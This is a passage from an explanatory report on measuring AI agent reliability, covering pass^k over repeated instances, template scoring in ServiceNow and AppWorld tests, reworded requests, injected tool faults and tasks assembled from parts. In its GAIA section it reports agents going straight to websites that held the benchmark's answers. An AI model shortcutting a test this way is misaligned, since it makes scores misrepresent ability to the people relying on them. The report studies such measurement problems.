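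Newer agents succeed more often but are still inconsistent. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times. Removing randomness from word choice made two of three smaller models more consistent and the third less consistent. On *E-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-step work in software products, Kimi-K3 solved 88% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 59% all three times.

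Repeated attempts at one instance measure how much the agent's success depends on luck. The same formula works when the k attempts cover k different instances of a template, but the result then also depends on whether the agent can handle the differences between them. The imaginary AndroidWorld agent from earlier can log expenses in only half the categories. If a tester repeats each instance, the agent's pass^k is 50% for any k. If the tester draws ten different expenses instead, the chance that the agent logs them all is about 0.1%.

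### Ten instances of each ServiceNow task

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle IT problems, equipment orders and similar requests. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this software using 33 task templates adapted from WorkArena, such as reporting an incident, sorting a list of users and ordering an iPad. Each template has ten seeds, which change the records and values but not the kind of operation, making 330 instances. Each agent attempted every instance once in the main experiment.

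A terminal agent writes commands that talk to the software directly, and a web agent clicks through the same software in a browser. Both ran on four models from early 2026. The table gives the estimated chance of success on one, three and ten different instances of the same template, averaged over the templates:

| Model | Terminal: 1 | Terminal: 3 | Terminal: 10 | Web: 1 | Web: 3 | Web: 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
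| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 65.5% | 45.5% | 69.4% | 46.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.5% | 57.9% | 33.3% | 62.1% | 31.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7% | 59.6% | 40.6% | 77.9% | 60.9% | 48.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.3% | 43.9% | 9.1% | 72.7% | 44.5% | 15.6% |

With ten instances and k = 10, a template counts only if the agent passed all ten. With GPT-5.4, the terminal agent passed all ten instances of 15 of the 33 templates and the web agent of 5, although their average success rates were less than eight points apart. The terminal agent was also more consistent than the web agent with Gemini, but less consistent with the two Claude models, so Bechard and colleagues don't claim that either way of operating the software is more consistent.

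If the GPT-5.4 terminal agent had had an independent 77% chance of passing each instance, it would have passed all ten instances of a template with probability 0.77¹⁰, or about 7%. It would then have fully passed two or three templates instead of 15, so its failures must cluster in certain templates. It failed all ten instances of five templates. Of its 254 passes, 150 came from the 15 templates it fully passed, which leaves 104 passes out of 130 instances (80%) in the remaining 13 templates.

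The five hopeless templates account for much of the clustering. Without them, the agent's success rate is 91%, and if its failures were independent, we would expect about 11 perfect templates.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's terminal agent had a similar average, passing 73.3% of instances, but its failures were spread over nearly all the templates. It passed every instance of only three templates and failed every instance of one. On the other 29 it passed about 73%. A company could give some templates to the GPT-5.4 agent and keep the rest for its staff, but it would have to check Sonnet's work on almost all of them. Sonnet's pattern is better for someone who can recognise a failure and try again.

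### What a user with one kind of task learns

For a user who needs only one kind of task, that template's own result is more useful than the average, which may be far too high or too low. Impersonation, for example, is a function that lets an administrator act as another user. The terminal agent failed all ten instances with every model, while the web agent passed 95%. The server reported success to the terminal agent, but the change depended on browser cookies that the agent never handled.

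For orders from the equipment catalogue, the terminal agent passed 96.1% of instances, averaged over the four models, and all ten instances in 69.4% of cases. If failures were independent, the second figure would be about 67%, so these failures look like occasional slips. For forms such as incident reports, the agent passed 89.0% of instances and all ten in 55.0% of cases. It never passed all ten when it had to read or calculate a displayed value, such as one on a dashboard chart.

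An agent can pass all ten instances of a template without being fully reliable on it. An agent with a true success rate of 90% passes ten independent instances 35% of the time, and one with a rate of 74% does so 5% of the time. Some of the 15 perfect scores may therefore be due to luck. If an agent passes eight instances, it may always fail on two particular sets of values, or it may have an 80% chance of passing on each set. Repeating the ten instances would distinguish between these explanations.

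Bechard and colleagues repeated the whole ServiceNow test three times with Gemini. The standard deviation of the overall success rate was at most 1.4 percentage points. An average can stay this stable while many individual instances switch between pass and fail, so the result is only weak evidence of consistency on a single template.

An "all ten" result can include runs that created unwanted extra records, because the success check looked only for the requested one. In one run the agent created two problem records instead of one and still passed. Bechard and colleagues found such duplicates on only 2 of 200 record-creation tasks with the terminal agent, so the duplicates can't have changed the scores much.

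### AppWorld's score for complete templates

In 2024, AppWorld made success on several instances of the same task template part of its standard scoring. The benchmark has nine simulated apps modelled on products such as Amazon and Spotify. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) reports 244 templates with three instances each. These instances include 168 in the normal test set and 417 in a harder "challenge" set with unfamiliar apps.

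*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes how three programs turn a template such as "Buy me {color} shirt in {size} size on Amazon" into a test. The first fills the blanks and prepares the apps' data. The second compares the data before and after the run, looking for every expected change and any unexpected ones. The third solves the task, and its solution has to pass the success check. This last step can reveal a success check that rejects correct work, something DigiWorld's automatic checks can't do.

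AppWorld reports two scores. *Task goal completion* is the share of instances the agent solved. *Scenario goal completion* is the share of templates, which AppWorld calls scenarios, for which the agent solved all three instances. The second score is therefore pass^3 over a template's three different instances.

| Agent | Tasks | Instances solved | Templates fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, standard agent | Challenge set | 45.8% | 34.5% |
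| Gemma 4 31B with a learned scheduler | Challenge set | 66.2% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Original versions of the AppWorld-UL tasks | 85.3% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | AppWorld-UL | 41.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | AppWorld-UL | 48.6% | 30.2% |

GPT-5.5's result on the original tasks corresponds to 87 of 102 instances (85.3%) and 24 of 34 templates (71%). Its 15 failures fell in 10 templates, but they could have fallen in as few as 5 or as many as 15. The same instance score could therefore have accompanied a template score anywhere from 56% to 85%. The failures were somewhat clustered, since the expected template score would have been 62% if they had been independent.

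AppWorld-UL changes the tasks so that the agent has to consult the user, for example because the requested shirt is out of stock. An instance counts as solved only if the agent also asks for all the information it needs. When the researchers supplied the missing information in advance, GPT-5.5 solved 78.1% of instances and every instance of 58.3% of templates, so most of its difficulty came from having to ask.

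The two Gemma results in *Neural Agent Compiler* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) show how the instance and template scores can measure the same improvement differently. The paper's scheduler decides whether an agent should act at once, wait for more information or prepare in the meantime. With the scheduler, the agent solved 276 instances, compared with 191 for the standard agent, but only 64 complete templates, compared with 48. Of the 85 additional instances, 48 correspond to the 16 additional complete templates. The template score ignores the other 37, which are in templates where the agent still failed at least once.

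The template score treats two successes out of three the same as none. That may suit someone who wants dependable automation, but the instance score is more sensitive and so more useful to a researcher testing whether a new method helps. The template score also can't show whether a failure came from difficult parameter values or an unlucky run. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* therefore reports a further score, the share of individual tasks that the agent solved in several runs.

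Scores for solving every instance of a template are comparable only if the number of instances per template is the same. An agent with an independent 95% chance of solving each instance would fully solve 86% of templates with three instances but only 60% of those with ten. AppWorld has three tasks per scenario, so its 70.6% for GPT-5.5 is more comparable to ServiceNow's 65.5% for three instances than to its 45.5% for ten, although the tasks and models differ.

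### METR's weights for large families

METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. It fits a curve of a model's success rate against task length to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The tasks come in families of unequal size, so a few large families could largely determine the curve if every task counted equally.

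Kwa, West and colleagues at METR dealt with this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which used 170 tasks. They gave each task a weight of

1 / √n,

where n is the number of tasks in its family. A family's total weight is then n / √n = √n. A family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a single task, instead of 16 times as much.

ServiceNow's and AppWorld's templates all have the same number of instances, so this weighting would leave their averages unchanged. Bechard and colleagues also tested agents on GitLab, a platform for managing software projects, and there the sizes vary widely. The 192 tasks come from 28 templates, with 20 instances for creating a repository (a store for a project's code) and just one for looking up a feed token, a code that gives access to a news feed. Their shares of the score under three rules would be:

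| Rule | Create a repository (20 instances) | Look up a feed token (1 instance) |
|---|---|---|
| Every instance counts equally | 10.4% | 0.5% |
| Each instance has weight 1/√n | 6.5% | 1.4% |
| Every template counts equally | 3.6% | 3.6% |

Bechard and colleagues counted every instance equally, so an agent that learned to create repositories would gain up to 10.4 points from that alone, even though the template may be large only because its instances were easy to write.

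The square root is a compromise between two extremes. If all instances of a template always passed or failed together, 20 of them would give no more information than one, and it would make sense to count every template equally. If their results were unrelated, each instance would add as much information as any other. How well the compromise works depends partly on the agent, since GPT-5.4's failures on ServiceNow were much more clustered than Sonnet's. A later section covers how such clustering affects confidence intervals.

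METR's rule rewards success across many families and gives credit for every task solved. It doesn't show whether an agent can be trusted with a whole family, because an agent that passes nine tasks out of ten still gets 90% of the family's weight. The weights also don't reflect how often people need each kind of task. A company that creates repositories every day and never looks up a feed token would do better to weight the templates by its own use, as driving engineers weight scenarios by exposure.

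### Families with a single instance

All these rules give the same score when each family has only one instance. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has one instance in each of its 24 task families, which range from rebooking a train journey to repairing software. This choice of variety over repetition lets the benchmark cover many kinds of work, but it can't show whether an agent that handles one disrupted journey would handle another.

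Fifteen open-weight models attempted each task once with the final information available from the start. Two of them completed 22 of the 24 tasks and three completed none. The models then attempted each task again with outdated information that was corrected when they first used it. Of the 360 model-task pairs, 52 changed from success to failure and 20 from failure to success. Neither condition was repeated, so it is unclear how many of these changes were due to the correction and how many to chance.

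Twelve of the tasks involve an action such as making a booking. Zhu and colleagues added two versions of each, in which the agent's first attempt at the action gets an unclear reply. The action has worked in one version but not in the other, so the agent has to find out which before it repeats the action or moves on. With both conditions and these extra versions, each model had 72 runs, for a total of 1,080 across all models. Zhu and colleagues stress that these runs cover only 24 tasks and shouldn't be counted as independent problems.

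When replies were unclear but the action had worked, the models completed 67 of 180 runs, close to the 70 of 180 they completed with clear replies. When the action had failed, they completed only 14 of 180. The two versions average 22.5%, but an agent could get much of that score by assuming that every unclear reply means success. If credit required completing both versions of a task, the score could be at most 7.8%.

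## Reworded requests, close variants and failing tools

Rewording a customer's refund request should be an outcome-preserving change, which means the correct result stays the same. Moving the order a day past the refund deadline is outcome-changing, because a different result becomes correct.

A lower success rate after a request is reworded is evidence of a fragile agent only if the new version means the same thing. Rewording can drop a detail, add a hint or make a clear instruction vague, while the success check still tests for the original result. The new themes in OpenApps carried less of this risk because they did not change the request.

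### Five rewordings of every task

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) ran the broadest of these tests, on 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to search the web, read files and give a short answer. From τ-bench, they used 26 airline tasks and excluded 24 others in which earlier researchers had found errors.

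Each agent attempted every task five times in its original wording. GPT-4o also wrote five new versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. The robustness score is

min(success rate after the change / original success rate, 1).

An agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. Rabanser and colleagues used the same formula for failing tools and changed data formats.

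The cap at 1 biases the score slightly downwards, because an agent loses points if it does worse after the change by luck but gains none if it does better by luck. If both success rates have a random error of about four percentage points around a true 60%, the average score is about 0.96 even though the change had no effect. The formula also compares only totals, so an agent that passed half the tasks in the original wording and only the other half in the new wording would get a perfect score.

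On GAIA, the rewording scores in Princeton's *Benchmark* range from 0.66 to 1.00 and average 0.82. Most of the leading models lost little on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that rewording has less effect on τ-bench because it offers few valid actions, whereas on GAIA a slight misreading can lead an agent to run an entirely different web search.

Answers posted online could also explain why success rates fall when questions are reworded. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, reports many cases in which agents went straight to a website that held GAIA's answers. An agent that found such a site by searching for the question's exact words might miss it after a rewording, and so score lower without being any worse at the task. The researchers blocked common copies of the answers for the final version, so this should now matter less.

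### What the new wording changed

Rabanser and colleagues told GPT-4o to keep all the original information. They then cleaned up the formatting and removed versions shorter than ten characters, but they do not report having people or another model check that the meaning was unchanged.

The published examples suggest that rewording can change the task. One question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A new version names both France and Paris, which saves the agent two steps. In a flight booking, "3 checked bags" becomes a few bags, "three total", which could include hand luggage. This second example uses a different rewording style from the one behind the main results. τ-bench compares the final database with the expected one, so an agent that booked the wrong number of checked bags would fail.

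The GAIA average of 0.82 therefore reflects both fragile agents and altered questions, in unknown proportions. Differences between agents are better evidence of fragility, because the researchers generated the rewordings once and reused them, so a badly reworded question would have been a problem for every agent. One agent with an original success rate of 73% scored 0.96, while another with 69% scored only 0.77.

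### Failing tools and renamed fields

When tools failed on GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their original success rate, and the other kept 62%. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that models handle technical failures gracefully.

Their test may have been too mild to establish this. A program triggers a fault, such as a timeout or a server error, in 20% of tool calls. But according to the published outline of its code, the program then retries the call up to three times, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, so a fault reaches the agent in only about 2% of its calls. In a task with ten calls, there is roughly an 80% chance that no fault reaches it.

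The researchers also changed the format of the data that tools return. In τ-bench they renamed `flight_number` to `flightNumber`, wrote "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00" and wrapped the response in an extra layer. A program makes these changes by fixed rules, so they are less likely than a free rewording to lose information. Most agents again scored above 0.9.

### Whether reliability kept up with accuracy

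The dashboard has separate pages for each model. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* contain these results:

| Model | Released | Success rate | Rewording | Changed formats | Tool faults | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
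| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.87 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Claude 3 Haiku got a perfect score for handling reworded requests, although it failed four attempts out of five, because it had few successes that rewording could turn into failures. GPT-5.2 scored 0.87, which means its success rate fell by 7.7 percentage points, or two of the 26 tasks. GPT-5.5's overall success rate did not fall when requests were reworded, but it fell by about six points when formats changed.

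Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability as the average of three scores: robustness, consistency between runs, and how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. They conclude that over two years accuracy rose rapidly but reliability improved only slightly, with moderate progress on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA.

Reliability improves more slowly than the success rate, but the raw figures overstate the difference because reliability starts higher and has less room to rise. Averaged over both benchmarks, the least accurate agent has a success rate of 17% and a reliability of 0.69, while the most accurate has 80% and 0.85. From the first agent to the second, the success rate rises by about three-quarters of the distance to 100%, and reliability rises by about half of the distance to 1.

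Part of the remaining lag comes from how Rabanser and colleagues define consistency. One component is (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on a task. It equals 1 if the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 if it passes half the time. On GAIA, the least accurate agent (13%) and the most accurate (79%) both scored 0.84 on this component. The researchers wanted a measure independent of ability, and in that respect it works. But most users want consistent success, and pass^k is a better measure for them because consistent failure scores 0.

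### Three dials

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) combines repeats, rewording and tool faults in a single function, R(k, ε, λ), which is the probability that an agent passes all k attempts at a task when the rewording has strength ε and the tools fail at a rate set by λ. The tests use 20 short tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping.

The fault setting, λ, is roughly the probability that the program interferes with a tool call. At λ = 0.2, it interferes with 17.5% of calls, and the agent has to deal with the result itself.

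The rewording level, ε, is harder to interpret. Each kind of edit has a weight, and ε is the sum of the weights of the edits applied. At 0.1, the edits are synonyms, new date formats and a different order of requirements. At 0.2, they also include irrelevant information, mid-request corrections and paraphrases. The value identifies a list of edits, but no measurement shows that a request at 0.2 is twice as far from the original as one at 0.1.

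Gupta tested two older models, each in two agent designs, with two attempts per setting. Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 96.9% of runs with the original wording and 88.1% at ε = 0.2, a difference of 14 failures in 160 runs. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. When Gupta combined rewording with faults, Gemini's fell to 84%. Because all these runs repeat the same 20 tasks, a few awkward rewordings could have caused much of the drop.

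The evidence comparing kinds of fault is weaker. Gupta reports that rate limits, which reject requests that arrive too quickly, lowered the pass rate most. Agents passed 93.75% of runs with rate limits alone and 96.25% with a mixture of faults, a difference of two runs out of the 80 in each condition. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, also note that ReliabilityBench covers only two models and short tasks.

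Gupta's test of a valid rewording comes from metamorphic testing, in which programmers change a program's input in a known way and check that the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. Two requests are equivalent if they should lead to the same final state, such as the same meeting in the calendar, whatever steps the agent takes. This definition is sensible, but it can't identify a bad rewording. If a paraphrase turned "at 09:00" into "in the morning", an agent that booked 10:00 would fail the check, and the failure would look like fragility in the agent. Similarly, if 2026-01-05 were rewritten as 01/05/2026, many readers would take it to mean 1 May. Gupta describes no separate review of the reworded requests.

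Faults can also change a task. An agent can retry after a timeout, but one kind of fault in ReliabilityBench returns out-of-date information. One of the benchmark's tasks is to book the cheapest flight, and an agent that reasons correctly from an old price list may still fail.

### Coding requests in users' own style

In the SWE-bench family of benchmarks, an agent edits a program in response to a real bug report or feature request from the code-sharing site GitHub, and hidden tests check the result. These reports are often long and formal. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared them with 718 requests that developers had sent to coding agents. In 88% of the developers' requests, the user stated only the problem, sometimes with a stray detail such as a link, compared with 7% of the benchmark's reports.

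*Saving SWE-Bench* (Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, 2025) had already rewritten such reports in the style of real requests. According to Kim and colleagues, that rewriting changed several properties at once, so it is hard to tell which one caused a change in performance. RealSWE varies content and style separately. It has 381 task families, and the versions within a family share the same code and hidden tests.

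Seven models attempted the original and the realistic versions three times each. On the realistic versions, success fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points (range 4.0 to 8.0). MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, so a developer who relied on the original scores might have chosen a different model. The seven did not include the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.

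With four of the models, Kim and colleagues then removed information step by step. For bug fixes, the average effects were:

| Step | Change in success rate |
|---|---|
| Rewrite in a casual style, keeping all the information | 0.0 points |
| Remove reproduction steps, computing environment and other details | −1.8 points |
| Also remove the desired behaviour | −8.0 points |

For feature requests, casual style lowered scores by 1.8 points on average, which was not statistically significant, and leaving out the reason for the request lowered them by another 3.4.

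The style result is the most thoroughly checked evidence here on rewording that leaves the required outcome unchanged. GPT-5.4 rewrote the reports under instructions to keep code, error messages and file names intact. Two people judged a sample of 100, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then audited every candidate for lost or altered meaning. These checks and an audit of how GPT-5.4 had sorted the information removed 22 of 403 task families. The auditing model agreed with the human verdicts on rewording 99% of the time, but because nearly all the rewordings were good, this doesn't show how many of the rare bad ones it would catch.

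Removing the desired behaviour is a different kind of change because the request no longer determines the expected result, even though that result stays the same. If a user writes only that a function crashes on empty input and should be fixed, the agent could stop the crash by returning an empty list or by showing a clear error message. The hidden tests may accept only the behaviour specified in the original report. Some of the 8 points therefore come from agents that failed to work out the intention from the surrounding code, and some may come from requests that nobody could have interpreted with certainty. People could separate the two by reading each short request alongside the code.

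The short requests are realistic, because users do write this way. But a real user can answer a question or correct a first attempt, and agents in RealSWE could not ask questions. Kim and colleagues recommend that coding agents ask what the user wants to happen before they start, or infer it and write it down.

Some of the source tasks also had defects. RealSWE draws on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that 391 of Pro's 731 public tasks were repaired and 89 were removed after a later review. A faulty test that rejects every solution lowers the success rate for both versions of a request, so it would make the measured drop smaller.

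### Close variants with their own answers

An agent that approved every refund would pass any number of reworded requests in which a refund was due. A tester needs a variant that changes the correct outcome, such as an order one day past the deadline, to expose it. With such variants, the tester doesn't have to prove that two texts mean the same thing. However, each variant needs its own correct answer, and the variants should be about equally difficult if the tester wants to compare success rates.

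GSM-Symbolic, which Apple researchers published in 2024, applied this idea to school mathematics. They turned existing questions into templates and filled the blanks with new names and numbers. Only the new numbers change the answer, and the template supplies the new one. The models of the time often did worse when the numbers changed, and they also did worse when the researchers added an irrelevant remark, which is an outcome-preserving change. Models have become far better at mathematics since then.

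*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests current models for similar weaknesses with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that the questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout. The answer therefore changes in some variants but not others. Kelly and colleagues published about a fifth of the questions, so outsiders can check those.

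The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Visual perception errors caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

Most of the fall from about 97% to 86% is expected from asking four times, because four independent answers that are each 97% likely to be right would all be right 89% of the time. The fall therefore doesn't mean that the variants confused the models. To find out whether the variants were harder, a tester would have to compare the success rate on the original questions with the rate on their variants. The 86% figure still matters to a user who needs every answer to be right.

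## Tasks assembled from smaller parts

Filling in a template's blanks rarely changes the steps of a task. An agent asked to refund €40 instead of €60 still has to look up the order, check the deadline and issue the refund. AndroidWorld's note-editing template is one exception, because one of its blanks determines whether the agent adds text or replaces it. But to test a different procedure, a developer normally has to write another template, as DigiWorld's developers did for 83 multi-step tasks. Alternatively, a developer can write small parts and a program that assembles them into tasks.

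### Game levels built by a program

Procgen, an early example from video games, is a set of 16 simple games that OpenAI researchers released in 2019. A program builds each level, including its layout and where and when objects appear. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of a game and then tested them on new levels of the same game. Agents trained on small sets of levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Closing this gap took as many as 10,000 training levels.

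In another experiment, the agents always played the levels in the same order and returned to the first one whenever they failed. They became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers then put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

This showed that an agent can do well in an unchanging environment without learning the skill the environment is meant to test, and that a few hundred variations may not prevent this. But the figure of 10,000 doesn't carry over to today's agents. Procgen's agents were small neural networks trained from scratch on a game for 200 million steps. A language model has already learned a lot about software and usually attempts a benchmark without being trained for it. It might need far fewer examples, or the tasks might have been in its training data, and we can't tell which from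 Procgen's results.

### Phone faults that combine

τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, assembles tasks for language-model agents. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, added technical support for a phone company. A customer, played by a second language model, complains of having no service, no mobile data or no picture messaging. The agent can change the company's records, but only the customer can operate the (simulated) phone, so the agent has to explain what to check and what to press.

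The tasks are combinations of small faults. For each fault, the developers wrote three pieces of code, which for aeroplane mode work as follows:

- The set-up switches aeroplane mode on.
- The fix is the action that switches it off again, here one by the customer.
- The check tests whether the phone is connected.

Faults that are alternatives or exclude each other belong to the same group. To build a task, the generator picks at most one fault from each group and combines the set-ups, fixes and checks of the chosen faults. It then runs the set-ups followed by the fixes and confirms that every check passes, so each task has at least one known solution. It also confirms that the task stays unsolved until the last fix is applied, which is meant to exclude combinations where a fault needs no fix of its own. DigiWorld's triviality check is weaker because it covers only the state before the agent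 acts.

The generator produces 2,285 tasks from 15 groups. If the groups could be combined freely, even one fault per group would give 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations, so the rules evidently exclude most of them. Assembling tasks from parts is still efficient, because adding one fault that is compatible with all the others would double the total.

Barres and colleagues selected 114 of the 2,285 tasks, each with two to nine faults, balancing the types of complaint and the number of faults. More than half of the selected tasks have at least four faults. Real phones presumably rarely have that many faults at once, so the average score doesn't estimate how often an agent would help a typical caller.

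### Success as faults are added

In 2025, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of these tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 49%. Success fell as the number of faults rose. Barres and colleagues analysed this pattern for two models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, whose success rates were close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions.

The mix of complaints also changes as the number of faults rises. Of the 51 tasks with two or three faults, 18 are about missing service and 17 about picture messages. Of the 29 with six or more, none are about missing service and 21 are about picture messages. Picture-message tasks are meant to be harder, because the agent may have to restore service first. Isolating the effect of an extra fault would require comparing tasks with the same complaint, but each complaint has only a few tasks at each number of faults.

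Some of the difficulty also comes from the conversation. When the agent controlled the phone itself, the success rate was 18 percentage points higher for GPT-4.1 and 25 points higher for o4-mini. Reviewers also found that the simulated customer's mistakes made success impossible in 3 of 50 telecom conversations.

Newer models do much better. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved 90% or 94% of a corrected version of the telecom tasks, depending on which model played the customer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 81%. The choice of customer can matter more than the choice of agent. DeepSeek 3.1 solved 53% when Gemini 3 Flash played the customer and 80% when GPT-5.2 did.

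Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has since corrected more of the tasks and added new tests in *τ³-Bench* (2026). *τ-Voice* (2026) turns the 114 telecom tasks and 164 others into spoken calls, which changes the conditions of each task but not its structure. Text agents that reason before they answer succeed about 85% of the time, while voice agents succeed 26% to 38% of the time with realistic noise and interruptions.

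### Starting from a sequence of actions

Keren and colleagues generated new task structures for τ²-bench by starting from the solution. Their program starts with a sequence of commands, such as looking up a booking, searching for flights and changing the booking, and a language model then writes a customer's story and data to fit. Developers usually write the story first and then determine which commands solve it.

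A language model judged only 6.7% of random command sequences plausible. The researchers therefore trained a simple statistical model on examples of plausible and implausible sequences to choose each command based on the previous two, which raised the share to 86.7%. They generated 2,000 sequences for each type of service, grouped similar ones into clusters and took one from each cluster.

To check that a task was solvable, Keren and colleagues had an agent attempt it with hints, which were the correct commands in shuffled order with some details missing. They conclude that a task that passes this check is almost certainly valid. They tested the check on existing tasks, 17 of which were known to be faulty, and their figures imply that two of the 17 passed. If faults were more common among newly generated tasks than among the existing ones, a larger share of the tasks that passed would be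 faulty.

The program then made the tasks harder, for example by making the customer less cooperative or adding a decoy flight with no seats left. On the resulting telecom tasks, Gemini 3 Flash's success rate was 55% or 61%, depending on the customer, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 72%. Keren and colleagues suggest that high scores on the old tasks often don't reflect robust ability.

The new structures may have contributed little to the drop. In the airline and retail tasks, the added difficulties lowered success by 36% to 55% relative to the same tasks without them. Gemini 3 Flash's total relative drop from the old tasks to the new ones was 53% for airline and 50% for retail. However, the easier versions had unusually explicit customer instructions, which could have hidden some difficulty with the new structures.

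### Testing whether parts are independent

Suppose an agent completes one part of a task in 90% of runs and another part in 80%, when each is tested separately. If the two results are independent, it should complete both in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of runs.

A different result is possible even when combining the parts makes neither one harder or easier. If the parts still fail in 10% and 20% of runs, the combined success rate can be anywhere from 70%, when they never fail in the same run, to 80%, when the stronger part fails only in runs where the weaker one does too. If the rate is below 70%, the combination must be causing failures. The agent might forget the second request, undo the first or run out of steps. If the rate is above 80%, the combination must be helping, perhaps because a search for one object also turns up the other.

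If the pair's success rate is between 72% and 80%, the parts tend to succeed or fail together. This can happen just because some settings are easier than others. Suppose half the kitchens are tidy and half are cluttered, and an agent always succeeds at both parts in tidy kitchens and always fails at both in cluttered ones. Each part then has a success rate of 50%, and so does the pair, compared with the 25% expected if the parts were independent.

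The test also needs many runs. With 100 runs, a rate of 72% has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, nearly half the width of the range from 70% to 80%.

τ²-bench can't provide this comparison because its smallest tasks already have two faults. A benchmark for household robots has both single and combined tasks.

### Household tasks in one, two or three parts

*SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests models that direct a simulated robot. The model chooses a skill, such as going to an object, picking it up or opening it, and a fixed program carries it out. The model gets back only images and must judge from them whether the action worked. In some tasks the program deliberately makes an action go wrong, for example by letting an object slip from the robot's grasp.

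The benchmark has 35 base templates, each with ten instances per simulator in BEHAVIOR and ProcTHOR, except for three templates that have no suitable scene in BEHAVIOR. This gives 670 single-part tasks. Another 50 two-part and 50 three-part tasks in each simulator bring the total to 870. Wei and colleagues included a task only after a program with full information about the scene had completed it. People later completed 95.4% of the tasks.

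The best model, GPT-6 Astra, had an average success rate of 42.1%, but its results varied widely between templates. In BEHAVIOR, it never completed the template that involves finding a dirty dish, washing it and putting it away, but always completed the one in which a container opens only partway and the model has to finish opening it. In ProcTHOR, its success rate ranged from 3.3% (one success across three runs of ten instances) for cooling an object and putting it somewhere else to 90% for switching on a device.

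The published group results allow a rough test of whether success on each part of a combined task is independent of success on the others. In the table below, "single" is the average success rate on single-part tasks. The prediction is the average of that rate's square and its cube, because half of the combined tasks have two parts and half have three.

| Model | BEHAVIOR: single | Predicted for combined | Actual | ProcTHOR: single | Predicted for combined | Actual |
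|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53% | 22% | 35% | 39% | 11% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 36% | 9% | 22% | 26% | 4% | 15% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 24% | 4% | 13% | 23% | 3% | 17% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17% | 2% | 9% | 23% | 3% | 17% |

All four models completed combined tasks less often than single-part ones, but much more often than they would if success on each part were independent. This is more surprising because combined tasks allow fewer calls per part. The limit is normally 24 calls for a single-part task, 36 for a two-part task and 48 for a three-part task. Running out of calls ended 70% of GPT-6 Astra's failed runs.

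The most likely explanation is that the prediction uses the wrong single-part rates. It assumes that combined tasks draw evenly on all the single-part tasks, but only compatible parts can share a scene, and these may be easier than average. In ProcTHOR, Qwen3.8-27B completed 17.3% of combined tasks but only 14.4% of routine single-part tasks, which would be odd if the parts were equally hard in both. Some scenes may also be easier for every part, as in the tidy kitchens example. To separate these explanations, a tester would have to run each part alone in the same scene as the combination. The combined results also pool two-part and three-part tasks, so they can't show how much adding a third part lowers the completion rate.

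### Rules in place of a list of parameters

The number of blanks in an assembled task depends on its parts, whereas a template has a fixed number. Putting a mug on a table involves an object and a destination. If the task also includes a dirty dish, it involves a sink, a tap and a place to store the dish as well. The tester therefore describes the whole collection of tasks with a rule for choosing and joining parts, much as an abstract driving scenario uses constraints to describe many courses of events.

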